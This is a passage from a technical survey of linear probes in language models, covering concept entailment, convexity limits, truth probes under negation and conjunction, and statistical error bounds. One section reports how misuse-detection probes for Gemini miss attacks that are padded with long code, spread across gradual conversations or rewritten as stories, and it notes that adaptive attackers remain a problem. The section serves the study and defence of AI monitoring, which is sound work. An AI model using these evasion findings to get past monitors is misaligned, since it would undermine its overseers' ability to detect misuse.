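A more basic problem is that a single failure can disprove an entailment but hardly changes an average. Suppose concepts A and B both have all 100 attributes equally strongly, so every scaled readout is 0.1 and the score is 0.5250. Reversing the sign for one attribute, so that A lacks something B requires, lowers the score only to 0.5245. Taking the lowest value instead of the average would expose the missing attribute. Even then, π_A describes the average of A's activations, so individual cases of A can still fall outside B.

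Xiong's examples of combining concepts have the same limitation. The combination "dog and wolf" should contain only things that are both, but its highest-ranked terms include "puppy", "terrier" and "beagle". These are sensible associations, but they would fail a test of entailment because a beagle isn't a wolf.

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, also define the relation between a concept and its parent as a strict implication, meaning that every instance of the child is an instance of the parent. The step they call verification is again a graded comparison. They cluster the average vectors of different classes into a tree, name the branches and score how closely the tree matches hierarchies made by people. Across 13 models that link images and text, trees built from text matched these hierarchies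 better than trees built from images. One tree built from images put birds and deer together under "avifaunal", a word for bird life, so the implication from child to parent is false for deer.

### Hierarchies as polytopes

Park and colleagues represent concepts such as "animal" and "bird" as vectors in a language model. They place "bird" under "animal" if every token for a bird is also a token for an animal. They argue that a category with natural subcategories forms a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, with one corner for each subcategory. Animals, for instance, would have corners for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 WordNet concepts in Gemma and found that the vectors roughly fit this structure.

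The right angle between the "animal" vector and the difference between the "bird" and "animal" vectors is a geometric sign of the hierarchy, but it doesn't put the "bird" half-space inside the "animal" half-space. The "bird" and "animal" vectors point in different directions, so some points in the full activation space are classified as "bird" but not "animal".

An entailment holds on a smaller domain, the convex hull of the token vectors. Park and colleagues prove that if a concept has a linear representation in their sense, its readout takes one fixed positive value on every token with the property and 0 on every other token. Rescaling that value to 1 gives exact readouts, r_bird and r_animal. Every bird token is also an animal token, so r_animal − r_bird is never negative on a token, and therefore never negative on a weighted average of tokens. The convex hull consists of these averages,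 so r_bird ≥ 0.5 entails r_animal ≥ 0.5 there, with certificate λ = 1.

Real readouts have some error, but the entailment can still be guaranteed if that error is bounded. If both readouts are ε-accurate on every token, r_animal is at most 2ε below r_bird anywhere in the hull. Raising the threshold for "bird" to 0.5 + 2ε therefore ensures that r_animal is at least 0.5 at every point in the hull that counts as "bird". Every bird token still passes the higher threshold if ε is at most 1/6.

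## Covering every case: indeterminate inputs, joint truth values and untested inputs

A guarantee about a domain must cover every case in it, including those nobody considered when fitting the probe. A linear probe gives one of two outputs for every activation, even when the question doesn't apply. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, ran a truth probe on every word of a text instead of only the last one. On the language model Llama-3-8B, the probe gave confident true-or-false outputs at words such as "the" and "city", before the sentence had made a claim. For one text that made a false claim and ended with a question, the output was "false" at the full stop and "true" at the question mark.

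### When a property and its negation are both convex

The yes-region and the no-region of a linear probe are both convex, and together they fill the space. Conversely, if a property holds in a region P and fails in a region N, both regions are convex and non-empty, and every activation lies in exactly one of them, then the boundary between P and N is a hyperplane.

The proof uses the separation theorem, which states that for any two non-empty convex sets without a common point, some hyperplane has one set on each side. So there are weights w, not all zero, and a constant b such that w·h + b is at least 0 on P and at most 0 on N. The theorem applies even though P and N touch, whereas the closest-points argument for finite lists doesn't. An activation where w·h + b is positive can't lie in N, so it lies in P, because every activation lies in one or the other. Likewise, every activation where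 w·h + b is negative lies in N. Only activations exactly on the hyperplane could belong to either region.

The same proof works inside any convex domain with an interior, such as the filled unit square.

Suppose A and B each have a half-space, with weights that point along different lines. Every pair of readouts then occurs somewhere in the space, so the counterexample from the filled square still applies, and "A and B" can be false at two activations but true at their midpoint. The region for "not both" is therefore not convex, so "A and B" can't belong to a scheme in which every property and its negation have convex regions.

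When half-spaces face the same way, combining them with "and" gives another half-space, but using "not" as well can produce a region that isn't convex. If A is x > 0 and B is x > 1, "A and B" is just B. But "A and not B" is the band between 0 and 1, and its negation is two separate pieces, so it isn't convex. If every region must be convex and we can use "not" and "and" freely, we can have only one property and its negation, plus "always" and "never".

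Gärdenfors's theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require a concept's negation to be convex. Tětková and colleagues point out that every convex set is an intersection of half-spaces, though possibly of infinitely many. Several linear probes combined with AND can therefore recognise a concept exactly if its region has flat sides, but a finite number of probes can only approximate a round region.

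The theorem assumes that activations can lie anywhere in the domain. If they occupy only isolated clusters, it doesn't matter how a probe classifies the empty space between them. With tight clusters at the four corners of the square, the probes x1 + x2 > 1.5 and x1 + x2 > 1.3 are both right about "A and B" on every activation, and they disagree only in the gap between clusters. A class made up of several separate clusters can still pass Tětková and colleagues' straight-line test, as long as the network assigns the empty space between them to the same class.

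But a guarantee for the clusters doesn't cover activations that fall in the gap between them. A text that mixes French and English may produce one, as may shifting an activation along a direction. Averaging activations over all the tokens of a text, a common way to get one classification per text, also produces points between clusters.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A truth probe divides all statements into true and false, but a model may have no information about some of them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore use three outcomes. A statement is true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if it supports the statement's negation strongly enough, and "neither" otherwise.

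They invented names to get clear examples of the third outcome. A program learned which letters tend to follow which in real city names and generated new names, such as "Staakess". They discarded any name that appeared in a geographical database or closely resembled a city in a web search, which left 219 of 500. No model could have learned whether "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is true. Adding real facts and falsehoods about cities, medicines and word meanings brought the total to about 22,700 statements, which they tested on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

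They used conformal prediction to let ordinary two-way probes abstain. This method uses a separate calibration set of labelled statements to record how well the readout usually fits the correct label. For a new statement, it keeps each label that fits better than the worst 10% of the calibration cases. If exactly one label remains, the probe gives that label. Otherwise, the statement counts as "neither". On average, the kept labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided that new statements come from the same distribution as the calibration set. The calibration set here contained only true and false statements, so the guarantee doesn't cover statements with invented names.

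With this method, a two-way probe abstains only when the readout falls in a band around the threshold. We have no reason to expect the readout for a statement with invented names to fall there, because the readout measures a single direction and an unfamiliar activation may differ from familiar ones in all the others. The results for Gemma-2-9B on the statements about cities were as follows.

| Method | Real truths classified as true | Invented: classified as true | Invented: classified as false | Invented: classified as neither |
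|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 50% | 5% | 0% | 93% |
| Two-way probe, difference of means | 90% | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Two-way probe, separate directions for truth and negation | 91% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two-way probe, principal components | 89% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Three-way probe | 87% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Two-way probes can also lean towards "true". In the chat version of the same model, the difference-of-means probe classified 79% of the invented statements as true. Asking the base model directly worked well for invented names, but the model also answered "neither" for 39% of the true statements.

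The three-way probe combines three linear probes, one for each outcome against the rest. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained each probe on all the tokens of a statement, because the signal may appear before the last token. The first fit requires only that at least one token score high in each statement with that probe's outcome. They then keep the highest-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and fit an ordinary linear classifier to them. Finally, they rescale the three readouts and convert them into probabilities. The combined probe also abstains when its probabilities are too close together, which happened for 13% of the true statements and 15% of the false ones.

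Most of the gain probably comes from having a third class in the training data. A simpler three-way classifier, which used only the last token, did nearly as well on new subjects. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random, it averaged 0.61 to 0.77, depending on the training subject, compared with 0.63 to 0.81 for the full method when the statements that method abstained on are still counted.

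The perfect score on invented names is a little suspicious because such names have unusual spellings, and a probe could learn to detect unfamiliar words rather than the model's lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their method needs testing on more natural examples. Opinions, vague claims and questions also lack a clear truth value, but nothing guarantees that their activations lie near those for invented cities, so a third outcome can be relied on only for the kinds of indeterminate input in the training data.

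Even on simple facts, the probes' scores depended on the subject. The probe trained on cities scored 0.96 on new statements about cities, but 0.62 on medicines and 0.63 on word meanings. The probe trained on word meanings transferred better, scoring 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on medicines. These figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best layer for each model and each pair of subjects.

### Why "not true" stops being convex

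A three-way linear classifier picks the outcome with the highest readout, so each outcome's region is convex, as in the last layer of an image classifier.

As an example, let x1 measure how true a statement seems and x2 how unfamiliar it is, and use the readouts

true: x1, false: −x1, neither: x2

At (−1, −4), the readouts are −1, 1 and −4, so the verdict is "false". At (3, 5), they are 3, −3 and 5, so the verdict is "neither". At the midpoint, (1, 0.5), they are 1, −1 and 0.5, so the verdict is "true". The "not true" region, which combines "false" and "neither", is therefore not convex, and no single linear probe can reproduce it.

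No choice of readouts can solve this for all three outcomes. By the partition theorem, an outcome and its negation are both convex only if the outcome fills a half-space. Disjoint half-spaces must face in opposite directions, so there can be at most two of them. At most two of the three outcomes can therefore have a convex negation, and two do only when the third fills a band between them. If one probe decides whether the question applies and a second decides between true and false, "neither" fills a half-space, but "not true" is still not convex.

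A third outcome also affects how we should interpret the fitted directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that their directions for "true" and "false" are far from opposite, and they conclude that models don't store truth along a single axis. Part of this result follows from the method, because the direction for "true" has to point away from both false and "neither" statements. If the three classes were centred on the corners of an equilateral triangle, the difference-of-means directions for "true" and "false" would be 120° apart, with a cosine of −0.5. A model that stores truth along one axis and familiarity along another could produce this triangle.

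### How many joint verdicts are possible

Three probes have eight possible patterns of yes and no, but at most seven of them can occur in a plane. Suppose A is x1 > 0.5, B is x2 > 0.5 and C is x1 + x2 > 1.5. No point gets a no from A and B but a yes from C, because two numbers that are at most 0.5 can't add up to more than 1.5. If C was meant to detect a property unrelated to the other two, at least one probe will be wrong on any input that has C's property but neither of the others. The missing pattern also means that a yes from C entails a yes from A or B everywhere in the plane.

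In general, m hyperplanes cut a space with d dimensions into at most

Σ C(m, i), summed from i = 0 to d

regions. To prove this, we add the hyperplanes one at a time. The newest one is itself a space with d − 1 dimensions, and the earlier hyperplanes cut it into pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two. The maximum for m hyperplanes in d dimensions is therefore the maximum for m − 1 hyperplanes in d dimensions plus the maximum for m − 1 hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions. (Cover's count of separable labellings follows the same kind of rule, with the roles of points and hyperplanes swapped.)

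| Probes | Dimensions | Patterns of yes and no | Patterns that can occur | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 5 | 1,024 | 638 | 62% |
| 20 | 5 | 1,048,576 | 21,700 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 10 | 1,048,576 | 616,666 | 59% |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

With twenty independent properties and a five-dimensional representation, at least one probe would thus be wrong for about 98% of the possible combinations of truth values, even if each probe did well on its own.

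Every pattern of truth values can occur when there are no more probes than dimensions and no probe's weights are a weighted sum of the others', because we can choose any list of readouts and solve for an activation that produces it. Large models usually meet these conditions, since a few dozen probes read activations with thousands of entries. The limit on patterns can still matter when a threshold is applied to every direction in a large dictionary of features. With 16,384 directions in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than 2^13,300 of the 2^16,384 patterns can occur. If the weights of twenty probes are all weighted sums of the same five directions, the limit for five dimensions applies, however many entries the activations have.

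Having every pattern available can be a drawback. With separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", only three of the eight patterns make sense. If the probes' weights are independent, some activations get a yes for both "true" and "false", and others get three noes. Picking the highest readout removes these contradictions, but it doesn't show that the chosen answer is right.

### What a clean test establishes

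Most probes have not been proved correct over a region of inputs, so the evidence for their reliability comes from testing. If a probe fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n or more, that chance is at most e⁻³, or just under 5%. So after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%. To show that a probe fails on fewer than one in a million inputs, we would need 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

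For the flawed probe that passed fifty tests on the unit square, the bound would have been 6%, and its actual error rate was 2.5%.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent. If 3,000 sentences come from 30 templates with 100 small variations each, a probe may get all the variations of a template right or all of them wrong. The test is then closer to 30 cases, and the bound is closer to 10%. The bound is also weaker for properties that are rare in the test. If only 1% of 3,000 inputs have the property, a perfect score includes only 30 correct detections, so the probe could still miss up to about 10% of inputs with the property.

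Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs from the same distribution as the test. If no input becomes more than c times as common in use as it was in the test, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of c. A rate of 0.1% could become 10% if the inputs that cause failures become a hundred times as common. There is no bound for inputs that could never have appeared in the test. Results can depend heavily on the dataset. In an example from Lee and colleagues, GloVe word vectors correctly answered 75% of the questions in one set of word analogies, but less than 30% in a larger set.

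### False alarms when the property is rare

A probe with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7% of short, harmless coding prompts.

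They don't report how common attacks are, so suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. A million prompts then include 100 attacks, of which the probe catches about 91. It also flags 0.7% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, or about 7,000, so only 1.3% of the alarms are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Showing that the rate is that low would take about 33,000 harmless test prompts with no false alarms.

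For this reason, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they chose the threshold. They also tested a cascade that uses the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and otherwise passes the prompt to a language model. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. However, an unfamiliar prompt can get an extreme score, and the cascade then doesn't pass it to the language model. The two-way truth probes had the same weakness with invented names.

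### Probes on longer and different inputs

Kramár and colleagues' main finding is that probes trained on short prompts can fail almost completely on long ones. Their work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. To build long test prompts, they added computer code to short requests, often until the prompt was close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. They placed the harmful request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. They also tested conversations that become harmful gradually, and attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

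| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Gradual attacks missed | Story attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% |
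| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails because it dilutes the request. Suppose every ordinary token has a readout of −1 and a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in 900,000 tokens of code. For the overall average to be positive, the request's tokens would need an average readout of about 9,000. With only 100 tokens of code, an average above 1 would be enough. The probe's weights can be equally good in both cases, but in the longer input the average activation falls deep inside the no-region.

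Taking the maximum causes the opposite problem, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each token in a harmless prompt independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. One of the probes that used maxima caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The linear probe in the second row takes the highest value of a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token. It missed few attacks of any kind but flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security.

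An attention probe computes an average using weights that depend on the activations, so it can learn to concentrate on suspicious tokens. This wasn't enough when the training data contained only short prompts. The selected probe computes such averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one, which limits the dilution and the effect of a single odd token. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it isn't a linear probe. Adding long prompts to the training data also solved the problem, but at 22 times the training cost.

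Despite its advantage on long prompts, the selected probe still missed 42.5% of the story attacks, only slightly fewer than the ordinary attention probe. No detector did best on all the test sets, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

A probe with a perfect score on the long attacks in this study could still miss up to about 1.3% of attacks of the same kind, since the reported percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks. All of these attacks were also made by adding code to a request, and a long legal document or novel could affect the scores differently.

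*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes another probe for cyber misuse. A language model labelled the training and test data in chunks, and the chunks it left unlabelled were excluded from both training and evaluation. In use, the probe still scores such chunks, but the measured error rate doesn't cover them. The paper reports tests on moving from simulated tools to working ones, but leaves open how well the probe transfers to other deployed systems and whether it would work on a model that deliberately tries to evade it.

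## How truth probes fare on negation, conjunction and inference

Truth is a demanding test case for linear probes because logic fixes how a probe's outputs on different sentences must relate. A probe that tracks truth must classify one of "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true and the other as false, and it must classify "A and B" as true exactly when it classifies both A and B as true. We can check these relations even when nobody knows whether the statements are true.

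In this task, "A and B" is a sentence with its own activation. The model has to work out the conjunction and the probe only has to read the result, so convexity doesn't rule out success. In the unit square examples, the probe itself has to work out the conjunction from a single activation.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built the rule for negation into the training of a probe. They wanted to find out what a model knows without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". One of the two texts is right and the other is wrong. A linear readout followed by the logistic function turns their activations into two probabilities of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text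 and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it 0 by always returning 0.5, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9 give a loss of 1.45.

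A probe that only detects whether the text ends in "Yes" would also get a loss of 0. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts. The loss also doesn't determine which side of the hyperplane means "true". In their tests they picked whichever labelling was more accurate, but they point out that a conjunction or disjunction could identify the "true" side. If two statements fall on opposite sides, their conjunction must be false and their disjunction ("A or B") true.

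Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers with a corrected threshold and 83.7% for a logistic regression trained on labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. UnifiedQA's representations therefore seem to contain knowledge that its answers don't reflect. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect, and most of the other models were robust to the added questions, so it isn't clear that the prompt misled UnifiedQA as intended.

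### Truth directions from labelled statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple labelled statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". They took activations from LLaMA-2 models at the full stop and used the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements as the probe's weights. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words.

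True sentences are often more probable than false ones, so a probe might detect plausibility instead of truth. Negated statements help separate the two. For statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement was 0.85, but it fell to −0.63 when the statements were negated. This is because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in", even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability disagree, so the models linearly represent information about truth beyond plausibility.

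Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label Spanish translations as true or false, and shifted the activations of false statements along a direction fitted to city statements and their negations. A difference-of-means direction closed 85% of the gap between the model's labelling of false and true statements, while a logistic-regression direction closed only 33%, although both probes classified the translations about equally well.

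But the direction fitted to likely and unlikely text closed 70% of the gap, even though it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. A strong causal effect on "TRUE" and "FALSE" labels therefore doesn't establish that a direction is the truth direction.

### Two objections

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed that earlier truth probes fail on negation. They trained small neural networks, not linear probes, on activations from LLaMA-30B. These probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37–41% on negated versions of those facts. When they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%.

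An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50% would be, because it means the verdicts tend to be reversed. That would happen if the probes mostly detected whether the things a sentence mentions belong together, as "Earth", "orbits" and "sun" do with or without "not".

The other objection is to consistency as a training signal. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters, returning 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, even though the outputs don't depend on which answer is true.

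They also proved that any CCS probe can be turned into a probe for any other feature without changing the loss. On each question where the two disagree, we replace both outputs with 1 minus their value. If the old outputs added up to 1.1, the new ones add up to 0.9, and the squared error is the same. (The proof uses a version of the loss that penalises outputs near 0 and 1 symmetrically.)

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear readout can compute them or that training finds them. A linear probe for the number of letters would need a direction for the XOR of that feature and the answer word. This is why the debate about CCS led to Marks's experiment on whether linear probes can read XORs.

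Farquhar and colleagues then showed that training does find unrelated features. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The simpler methods mostly separated banana from shed, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, some of them with 100% accuracy. The feature a CCS probe learned depended on its random starting weights.

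A more realistic version replaced the random words with the opinion of a character named Alice, whom the prompt described as an expert. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt only described her attitude to companies in general terms, almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

The consistency loss may not contribute much to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that taking the main direction of variation in the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations works 97–98% as well. A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), also traces the problem to prominent differences. It explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the answer word, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

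Labels solve the banana problem, because a random word doesn't predict them. But a probe trained on labels can still learn a feature other than truth that correlates with truth throughout the training data, which is the problem Levinstein and Herrmann found.

### One direction for truth and one for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions. The polarity of a statement is whether it is affirmative or negated. In their account, an activation is roughly

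μ + t·g + t·n·q

Here μ is an average activation, t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and n is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector q also separates true from false statements, but with the opposite sign for negated ones.

The second direction, q, could encode whether the city is in the country, which is useful for a model to work out before it takes "not" into account. The product t·n is 1 for both "Paris is in France" (true and affirmative) and "Paris is not in France" (false and negated). It is −1 for both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia".

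This makes q an XOR direction, combining truth with negation, so the earlier argument about such directions applies. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns both g and q. On negated statements, it works if g is longer than q, does no better than chance if the two are equally long, and labels true statements false and false ones true if q is longer. Marks and Tegmark found all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for affirmative statements. In later layers, the two directions were at right angles, and finally the same.

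Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels q and leaves g. Bürger and colleagues' classifier, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it, fits one direction to truth and another to polarity, projects each activation onto both, and fits a logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. They reported 94% accuracy on simple statements. On lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, Bürger and colleagues reported 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. But this is the same two-way probe that classified every statement about invented cities as false, so handling negation well doesn't make a probe reliable on unfamiliar input.

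*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that a probe that separates correct from incorrect outputs transferred better when trained on more than 40 datasets, and that the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples.

### Negation depends on the model and the layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures on negation come more from the model than from the probe. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones.

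| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Starting with the chat version of Llama-2-13B, the kind of probe made little difference. When Llama-3.1-8B was given random weights as a control, the probes' AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58. The truth direction therefore comes from training the model.

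Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low threshold. They also tested each model at only one layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each class. That ratio can be high at a layer where the polarity direction is still strong.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false nearly perfectly on new statements of that kind from layer 4 on. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, it worked well on negated statements too.

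The two directions account for this change. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12 of a similar model, so Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, which may be why their probes failed on two of the six topics.

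A probe's accuracy on simple facts does not reveal these failures. Someone who picked layer 5 because the probe was already nearly perfect on simple facts there would end up with a probe that classifies "Paris is not in France" as true.

### Conjunction, disjunction and harder tasks

Bao and colleagues also trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on single affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". Every probe scored above 0.5 on every topic. On three topics, the scores were clearly higher for "and" than for "or".

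An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't show that the model has combined the two truth values. Suppose half of the test conjunctions are true, and the three kinds of false conjunction are equally common. A probe that detects only whether the second statement is true then has an AUROC of 0.83. It gets the same score on disjunctions if half are false and the three kinds of true disjunction are equally common.

A probe can have a perfect AUROC on conjunctions and on disjunctions, tested separately, even if it ignores whether the sentence contains "and" or "or". Suppose its readout is the number of true statements in the sentence. True conjunctions get 2 and false ones get 0 or 1, while true disjunctions get 1 or 2 and false ones get 0, so the AUROC is 1 on both tests. The mistake shows up when the same threshold is used for both. If one statement is true and the other false, the readout is 1 whether they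 are joined by "or", which makes a true sentence, or by "and", which makes a false one, so no threshold can classify both correctly.

Poulis and colleagues found that their probe for simple facts transferred well to conjunctions in later layers. It failed on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. They also tried training on harder tasks.

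| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Counting among five cities | the same task | 0.82 |
| Counting among two cities | counting among five | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic with two operations | arithmetic with three | below 0.65 |
| Arithmetic with one operation | facts, negations and conjunctions | 0.96 |

With two cities, "exactly 2" means both are in the country, so the model can treat the sentence as a conjunction. Performance began to drop with lists of three, where the model has to keep count. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model can look up the facts, and break down when it has to store intermediate results.

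This could be a limit of the models more than of the probes. Poulis and colleagues didn't check how well the models answer these questions, and they probed only the last token. If an 8-billion-parameter model can't count the German cities by the full stop, no probe can read the correct answer there.

The wording of the prompt also affects truth probes. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the best directions for simple facts, negations and conjunctions were almost at right angles to those found without the question. In some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse on prompts that included it. But probes trained with such instructions transferred better from arithmetic to facts, reaching an AUROC of 1.0 when the training task had one operation. A model apparently represents a statement's correctness more uniformly when it has been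 asked to judge the statement.

### Adding premises

A conclusion should become more credible after a premise that supports it, and stay the same after an irrelevant one. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested whether probe outputs follow this pattern in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), using four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest days, and the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The probe reads the activation after a proposed answer, either "December" or "June".

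The results below are for logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B. The last two rows show the effect of useless premises divided by the effect of relevant ones. A value of 1 means that both kinds of premise moved the probability equally far on average, and 0 is ideal.

| | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability with no premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After premises that support the answer | 0.78 | 0.92 |
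| After premises that contradict it | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Effect of random characters | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Effect of unrelated premises | 0.90 | 0.58 |

A truth probe's probabilities move in the right direction after relevant premises, even if the probe never saw a premise in training. But random characters moved one probe's output as far as relevant premises did. Another probe was 96% accurate, yet useless text still moved its output about half as far as a real premise did. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe responds only to relevant premises.

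The prompt can also state that a premise is incorrect. The premise should then no longer count as support if the model's truth judgements are based on the prompt, but the statement should have no effect if they are based on the model's own knowledge. Schouten and colleagues measured how far models depart from each pattern. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was closer to the first pattern than the base version was. Its truth direction therefore partly reflects claims in the prompt, even where they conflict with the model's own knowledge.

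They then shifted the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B towards "false" along the probe's direction, in layers 8 to 14, and read the answer's probability along the same direction. Supported answers became less probable, by up to about 10 percentage points, and contradicted answers became more probable. This is better evidence that the direction plays a role in inference than a change in the words "TRUE" and "FALSE", because shifting one statement changes the assessment of another in the way logic requires. The effect is modest, so other parts of the activation probably matter too.

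### Correct verdicts and coherent verdicts

Transfer tests like those of Bao and Poulis score each type of sentence separately, comparing the probe's output on "A and B" with a label. Coherence instead concerns how the probe's outputs relate to each other. It requires the probe to classify "A and B" as true exactly when it classifies both A and B as true, whether or not those classifications are correct.

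A probe that makes no errors is logically coherent, because true statements cannot contradict each other. If a probe does make errors, we can infer little about its coherence from its accuracy alone. For example, if a probe is 95% accurate on each of A, B and "A and B", its three outputs could be consistent in every case or inconsistent in up to 15% of cases, depending on where the errors fall.

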